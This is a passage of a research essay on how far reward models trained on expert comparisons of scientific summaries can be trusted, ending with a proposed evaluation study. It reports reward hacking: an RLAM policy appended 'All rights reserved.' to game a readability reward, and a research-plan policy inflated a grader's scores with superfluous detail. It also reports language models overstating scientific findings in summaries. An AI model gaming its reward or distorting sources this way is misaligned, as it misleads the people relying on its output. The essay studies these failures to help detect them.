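The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls, so a smaller b allows more optimisation before the texts get worse. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Policy size had little effect on when the gold score peaked.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

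These experiments used language models from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran similar ones with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gain they could reach grew roughly with the square root of ln M, so increasing M from 600 to 6,000 helps slightly more than increasing it from 6,000 to 60,000. The close fit makes a threshold at 2,000 comparisons unlikely, so the one in the earlier experiments may have been specific to the older models.

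Their theory also gives a rule for how much to optimise, which is to let the KL divergence grow in line with ln M. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about ln N − 1, so N should grow in proportion to M. A developer with a tenth of the comparisons should choose among about a tenth as many summaries. The experiments tested how the peak gain depends on M but did not test this rule directly.

The smallest set in that study had 600 comparisons but covered only two prompts, with 300 comparisons each, whereas geneticists making 600 comparisons could judge summaries of 600 papers. The gold model also applied a single standard throughout, even when the researchers added random noise to its choices. Neither study trained reward models on one field and then optimised texts in another, where over-optimisation might begin sooner.

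Training a policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the pattern and may have made it worse.

### Pairwise accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

The evidence that higher pairwise accuracy reliably leads to a better policy is poor, so a developer may need to train a policy on each reward model to choose among them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained against them.

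*RewardBench 2* (2025) used reward models both for best-of-N and for training policies with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm also used in the Reddit study. The table shows six reward models that suited the policy well because they came from the same family of language models as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. The last two columns give the resulting performance on other tasks.

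| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | After PPO | With best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| 6 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 51.2 |

The benchmark scores differ by almost nine points, but the results after PPO differ by less than one. Other reward models, from a different family or trained on different prompts, scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-N but did worse in PPO. Good best-of-N results therefore do not guarantee that a reward model is safe to train against.

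A reward model reused in a new field, such as one trained on immunologists' choices and applied to genetics, might rank existing summaries acceptably but still work poorly as the reward for training a policy to write new ones. Neither benchmark study used expert comparisons of scientific summaries, so the size of this risk is unknown.

### Simplifying abstracts with a readability reward

Two studies have trained policies on scientific text, but neither used a reward learned from experts' choices between summaries. In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Clark and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, to rewrite abstracts for readers without a college degree. They first fine-tuned it on abstracts from the journal PNAS, each paired with its authors' significance statement for non-specialists, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in a method they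 call RLAM.

The reward is a simple formula that favours common words and short sentences. It measures how common a word is by the logarithm of its frequency in English Wikipedia, so "big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model.

The researchers measured readability with the Automated Readability Index, which estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text. The original abstracts averaged 18.9, the fine-tuned model's versions 15.5 and the best RLAM model's versions 12.5, about the end of high school. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the versions' similarity in meaning to the authors' significance statements, which was 0.64 before and 0.63 after on an automatic measure.

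The readability index depends on sentence length and word length, so an improvement was almost certain once training rewarded short sentences and common words. The index does not measure whether the simplified abstracts were still accurate. Three of the researchers (a librarian, a computational linguist and an information scientist) checked ten rewritten abstracts from each model by hand and found no invented claims. However, even if 26% of a model's abstracts contained invented claims, a sample of ten would include none of them about one time in 20.

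The checkers also lacked the expertise to judge some of the abstracts. One abstract reported that zinc inhibits the "outward movement" of part of a protein channel, while the simplified version said only that zinc stops the channel's parts from moving. The researchers could not tell whether leaving out "outward" made the claim false. This problem is similar to writing "gene" for "region", and the reward cannot detect either error because it never compares the new text with the original. A sentence claiming that scientists found the gene for milk could score higher than a longer, accurate one.

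The policy also learned to exploit the formula by ending some texts with phrases such as "All rights reserved." Adding this three-word sentence to a text of five 20-word sentences lowers the average sentence length from 20 words to 17.2. These endings became more common as training continued. When the researchers gave sentence length more weight, the endings appeared within a few hundred steps. They therefore reported results from a version saved just before training became unstable.

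RLAM shows how quickly a policy trained on scientific text can learn to exploit a loophole in its reward, even with a KL penalty. This loophole was easy to spot because the reward was a short formula and the added phrases had nothing to do with the science. Faults in a learned reward model could be much harder to trace. RLAM can't show whether a reward model generalises from a few expert choices, because its reward wasn't learned from any.

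### Rubric rewards for research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a reward that does take the content into account. They trained Qwen3-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, to write research plans. From each of thousands of papers, another language model extracted a research goal and a rubric of ten requirements that a good plan should meet. A copy of the original Qwen3-30B then graded each new plan. The reward was the share of requirements the plan met without breaking any of seven general guidelines, minus a penalty if it was too long or in the wrong format.

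To test the result, 25 experts in machine learning compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals in their field. Three experts judged each pair, and each was allotted 45 minutes per judgement. The table gives the share of judgements that favoured the trained model.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the requirements | 77.1% |
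| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The experts preferred the trained model's plans overall but found them harder to carry out. The grader's scores did not reflect this problem. During training, its ratings for efficient use of money and effort rose, while those from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, fell. After about 120 training steps, the grader's overall scores also kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. The researchers used the version of the model from step 100.

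They trained without a KL penalty, after finding in a smaller experiment that removing it raised the share of requirements met, as judged by Claude, from 23.3% to 29.7%. This doesn't contradict the Reddit results, because a developer can also limit over-optimisation by stopping training early. But the developer then needs a better judge to decide when to stop. For genetics summaries, that could mean asking geneticists to compare new summaries during training.

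Goel and colleagues also tested transfer between fields. In relative terms, a model trained only on medical research goals scored 15% higher than the original model on machine-learning goals and 17.5% higher on goals from recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects. It also scored higher on the preprint goals than the model trained on preprints.

Three language models, rather than human experts, scored these transfers. One of them, Claude, had also helped to select the rubrics and the training step. On the machine-learning plans that experts did judge, the three models' majority choice matched the experts' consensus with a kappa of only 0.30, which corresponds to roughly 65–70% agreement for a choice between two plans.

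The transfer result is also more about the policy than the reward. The model trained on medical goals had apparently learned to write more thorough plans, which helped in other fields too. But the judges had a new rubric for every goal, taken from the paper the goal came from. A reward model trained on immunologists' choices would have no such rubric for a genetics paper.

Rubrics could provide that help for summaries. A rubric for the cattle paper could require the summary to say that the researchers narrowed down a region, not that they found a gene. Machine learning experts rated 84% of the rubric items for their field as at least necessary for a good plan, but nobody in the study asked geneticists whether a rubric covers what they want from a summary.

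## A study that would show whether the reward tracks experts

None of the experiments so far trained a reward model on experts' choices between short scientific summaries and then tested it on longer summaries and on summaries from other fields. The study proposed here would do this. Its sample sizes depend on assumptions that a pilot study should check.

### Training set and test grid

The researchers would choose three fields, for example immunology, genetics and economics, and three summary lengths of about 25, 75 and 190 words. Immunologists would compare 1,000 pairs of 25-word summaries, each pair summarising a different paper, and the researchers would train a reward model on these choices. They would then test the model on all nine combinations of field and length, with 500 pairs in each. Two experts in the relevant field would judge each test pair.

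Comparing the 25-word genetics summaries with the 25-word immunology summaries isolates the effect of changing field, and comparing the 25-word immunology summaries with the 190-word ones isolates the effect of changing length. The full grid also shows whether both changes together reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a reward model could lose four points of accuracy from either change alone and 20 from both together.

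The test should share no papers, authors or summary-writing models with the training set. Its papers should also be newer than the reward model's base language model, whose training data may include older papers and discussions of them. The same new models should write the summaries in all nine cells. Any drop in performance from unfamiliar writing will then affect the immunology cells too, so the researchers are less likely to mistake it for an effect of field or length.

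The immunologists who judge the test pairs should also be new. If they had supplied the training choices, the reward model would already have learned their tastes, an advantage it wouldn't have with geneticists.

Experts would have to choose one summary so that the formula for the agreement ceiling stays usable, but they could add that they saw no real difference. Both the experts and the reward model would have access to the full article, since an important caveat may appear only near the end.

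### How many pairs the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for this kind of test. With n independent pairs and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 65% accuracy, 100 pairs leave an uncertainty of about 9 points either way and 500 pairs about 4.

Comparing two fields takes more pairs because both accuracies are uncertain. The number needed in each field is

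n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real fall of the stated size.

| Fall in accuracy | Pairs needed in each field |
|---|---|
| 70% to 65% | about 1,370 |
| 70% to 62% | about 550 |
| 70% to 60% | about 350 |

With 1,370 pairs in each of the nine cells, the experts would have to judge 12,330 pairs, so using 500 per cell is a compromise. It gives the study a good chance of detecting a loss of about eight points between two cells, the average loss when Le and colleagues moved reward models between collections of helpfulness comparisons. The study would often miss a five-point loss. Pooling the three lengths gives 1,500 pairs per field, so the study can detect smaller losses between whole fields.

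Comparing eight cells with the 25-word immunology cell also creates eight chances of a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one would be 34%. Holm's procedure, which the software library *evalci* (2026) includes, corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on.

### Why shared papers and annotators reduce the information

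The formulas assume that every pair provides independent evidence. But if the reward model misreads a paper, it will probably misjudge several pairs of summaries of that paper, so the second pair adds less information than the first. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times as large as the usual formula gave. The questions therefore provided as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correct standard error was 1.10 times as large as the formula gave. Because the effect varies this much, the study has to estimate it from the data.

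The proposed study would use each paper once at every length. This helps when comparing lengths, because a difficult paper tends to lower accuracy at all three, so much of its effect cancels out. For comparing fields, this design would give slightly weaker evidence than 1,500 separate papers.

Pairs that share an annotator count for less too. If one geneticist has unusual tastes, the reward model will do badly on many of that person's choices. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives the factor by which such groups inflate the variance:

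design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of votes in each group and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. Suppose the reward model's accuracy against individual experts varies with a standard deviation of about seven points, which makes ρ about 0.02. That seems negligible, but if ten experts each judge 100 pairs, the design effect is 2.98, and their 1,000 votes are worth only about 340.

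The two votes on each pair also overlap. If experts agree 75% of the time and the reward model matches one expert 65% of the time, the correlation between its results on the two votes is 0.45. Adding both effects gives approximately the following for a cell with 500 pairs and 1,000 votes:

| Experts per field | Pairs per expert in each cell | Equivalent independent votes | Margin at 65% accuracy |
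|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 290 | 5.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 550 | 4.0 points |

The study should therefore recruit 50 experts per field. *GYROval* also gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for reliable standard errors that allow for grouping.

Experiments suggest that ignoring which annotators gave which ratings can lead a study to collect far too few. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, ran simulations with social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When the researchers ignored that the same people rated a whole batch, 500 ratings seemed enough to distinguish two models by accuracy. When they took it into account, they needed 2,500. The fivefold increase is imprecise because they tried only a few sample sizes, and none between 1,000 and 2,500.

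The proposed study needs second votes because it has to measure how often experts agree in every cell. With 500 pairs, it could do so to within about four percentage points. Second votes would be less efficient if the only aim were to measure accuracy. Two votes on each of 500 pairs give as much information as about 690 independent votes, before allowing for shared annotators, while one vote on each of 1,000 pairs would give 1,000. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that, for a fixed budget, rating more documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

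### Planting realistic errors

The researchers would also plant one error in each of a set of accurate summaries. These errors should include the swap of "region" for "gene" suggested earlier, as well as errors that language models often make.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, documented one such family of errors. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two researchers then checked each text for three kinds of broad conclusion:

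- A claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no word like "many" or "some" to limit it.
- A result in the present tense, which implies that it holds beyond the people studied.
- A recommendation to act.

A third researcher, who did not know who or what had written the texts, checked 100 of them. Agreement was high, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95.

On 100 medical abstracts, the six newer models (from 2024 and 2025) often introduced a broad conclusion where the abstract had none. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, the rate ranged from 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 71% for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually raised the rate. DeepSeek's rose from 29% to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%.

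Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of the full articles with summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Odds ratios can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' would. Current models may behave differently, but the errors are still useful templates because they read well and are easy to miss.

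One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The abstract said that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them, leaving out the doses and the 26-week period.

The proposed study would use 200 altered summaries per cell, 50 for each of four errors: a wrong fact, a dropped caveat, an overstated finding and an unsupported recommendation. At 90% accuracy, 200 pairs give a margin of error of about four percentage points. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, so an expert would have to confirm that each altered claim goes beyond the paper.

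The altered summary must also stay the same length, so the researchers can't simply delete a caveat. In a summary of the cattle paper, they could replace "in the seven bulls studied" with "in dairy cattle more generally", which is also five words.

The study would also give each test expert two of these pairs per cell, mixed in with the ordinary ones, to measure how often experts themselves notice the errors.

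### Checks against simpler explanations

High accuracy across the grid could still have an uninteresting cause. The table lists each check and the explanation that a good result would rule out.

| Check | Explanation it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Pairs matched for length | The reward model only tracks length |
| Pairs in which experts prefer the shorter summary | Good average accuracy hides a bias towards long summaries |
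| Planted errors | The reward model judges style and misses false claims |
| A baseline that uses length alone | Experts' choices are predictable without reading the summaries |
| An untrained LLM judge | A general language model does just as well without the 1,000 expert choices |
| A reward model trained on lay labels | Non-experts' choices teach the same thing more cheaply |
| Expert judgement of texts optimised against the reward | The reward model ranks existing summaries well but fails when a developer relies on it to pick new ones |

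Half of the pairs in each cell should match in length to within a few words. The rest should vary widely, because a bias can stay hidden while length gaps are small, as the earlier worked example showed. The researchers can't know in advance in which pairs the experts will prefer the shorter summary. If experts preferred it in 40% of the 250 unmatched pairs in each cell, there would be only 100 such pairs per cell, so the researchers should pool the three fields. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that the usual margin-of-error formula is unreliable below a few hundred items, particularly when items come in groups.

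The length baseline always chooses the longer summary or always the shorter one, whichever worked better on the training pairs. If it reaches 62% on the unmatched pairs and the reward model reaches 64%, the reward model adds little on those pairs.

For the lay-label check, non-experts would judge the same 1,000 training pairs, and the researchers would train a second reward model on their choices. Only the source of the labels would differ, as in the off-target comparison in *TIGER*. The two models may differ most on overstated findings. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated research conclusions on five-point scales. One question was how widely the finding applied. For unqualified claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", psychologists'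 ratings on this question were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and it rated such claims' credibility 1.05 points higher. An untrained LLM judge might therefore also be lenient towards overstated findings.

These comparisons between scorers need no extra expert votes, because every scorer can rank the same test pairs. They are also more precise than comparisons between fields. If two scorers' mistakes on those pairs have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between their accuracies is half what it would be if their mistakes were uncorrelated.

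Finally, a language model would write 256 summaries of 75 words for each of 200 new papers per field. Experts would compare a randomly chosen summary with the one the reward model scores highest among 16, and another randomly chosen summary with the one it scores highest among all 256. If experts prefer the top-scoring summary 60% of the time, 200 pairs with one vote each are enough for about 80% power to distinguish that rate from 50%. A strong preference at 16 that disappears at 256 would suggest over-optimisation.

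The experts would make about 14,500 judgements, including one check of each altered summary and four repeat votes by each test expert, cast at least two weeks after the original votes. If comparisons at the three lengths take 5, 10 and 15 minutes and a check takes 5, the total is about 2,200 hours. The 1,000 training comparisons would take 83 of those hours, so a developer with a small budget could not afford this test for one reward model. It would make more sense as a shared benchmark, with some of the experts' choices kept private so that developers can't train on them.

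### Comparing a scorer with experts

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of 230 financial questions from real users, shows how researchers can validate an automatic evaluator. The evaluator scores each answer against a list of requirements and subtracts points for factual errors. Two of three senior financial experts independently compared each pair of answers without knowing which systems had written them or how the evaluator had scored them. Experts could declare a tie, and the third expert resolved disagreements.

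On randomly chosen pairs, the evaluator agreed with the experts' final preference 73.3% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This doesn't show that the evaluator was better than an expert, because the final preference had been adjudicated, which removes some individual error. If we ignore ties and keep the assumptions behind the agreement ceiling, a fourth expert would match the majority of three between 71% and 77% of the time, a range that includes the evaluator's result.

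The proposed study should use the same blinding but keep the individual votes. It can then compare how often the reward model agrees with one expert to how often a second expert agrees with that expert on the same pairs.

*AgenticFinBench* also tested its evaluator on pairs whose ranking changed when the evaluator took factual errors into account. Agreement with the experts on these pairs was only 66.1%, but it was 19.9% without the factual check. The planted errors would similarly test cases in which style and accuracy favour different summaries.

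### What the results would mean

Suppose the reward model is 70% accurate on 25-word immunology summaries, where experts agree with each other 75% of the time. The table gives three possible results for 25-word genetics summaries.

| Reward model's accuracy | Agreement between experts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 75% | Supports generalisation to genetics |
| 58% | 75% | Refutes it |
| 62% | 64% | May show only that geneticists disagree more |

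A result of 69% would mean an estimated loss of one point, give or take five or six, so the study could rule out a loss of ten points but not a loss of five. The researchers should decide before the test how large a loss they would accept. To support the claim that it generalises, the reward model would also have to beat the length baseline and the LLM judge in the new field, detect planted errors there about as well as in immunology, and choose summaries that geneticists prefer.

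Accuracy of 58% would mean that geneticists still agree on what makes a good summary but the reward model has failed to learn it from immunologists. The model would also have failed if accuracy held up but geneticists disliked the summaries it selected, or if it often chose the version with a planted error.

The 62% result is the hardest to interpret. With agreement of 64%, the ceiling lies somewhere between 64% and 76%, so the reward model could be close to the ceiling or well below it. The repeated votes would help explain the disagreement. If geneticists repeat their own choices 90% of the time, they have stable but different standards, but if they repeat them only 65% of the time, the summaries are probably too similar to rank.

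The researchers could also train a reward model on 1,000 comparisons by geneticists, which would take another 83 hours of expert time. If it did no better than 62%, the move from immunology would have caused no loss that that many comparisons in the new field could recover. If it reached 70%, the original reward model would have failed to generalise despite the disagreement.

If the reward model scored 55% on the 25-word immunology summaries, the rest of the grid would be useless as a test of generalisation, because the model would have learned too little to show a clear drop on other lengths or fields.

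### Preference, accuracy and usefulness

One objection is that experts may prefer a summary that is wrong, or one that its intended readers can't use. Agreement between experts doesn't rule this out, because they can share a mistake. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on multi-stage data analysis, three expert reviewers were unanimous on 26 of 30 decisions, but the researchers say that agreement alone doesn't show that a shared judgement is correct.

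The planted errors partly answer the objection about accuracy, because the right choice doesn't depend on anyone's preference. The ones hidden among the experts' ordinary pairs also measure how reliably experts prefer the accurate summary. If geneticists chose the false version 20% of the time, a reward model that imitated them perfectly would make the same mistakes, and the developer would need a separate check of the facts. However, planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to include.

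Usefulness depends on the reader. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific and technical disciplines preferred a language model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. But replacing terms such as "NP-hard" with everyday paraphrases made some summaries less precise. *FactPICO* (2024) found that plain-language summaries of medical research by GPT-4 and Llama-2 contained more false additions than those by Alpaca, an older and weaker model.

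Geneticists' preferences are a sensible target for summaries that help geneticists choose what to read, and the proposed study measures those preferences directly. For summaries aimed at cattle breeders or the general public, the researchers should test what readers learn. They could give one group summaries selected by the reward model and another group randomly chosen ones, then ask both which of several statements the paper supports. If the first group more often wrongly believed that the cattle study had found a gene, the reward model would be unsuitable for those readers, even if geneticists liked its choices.
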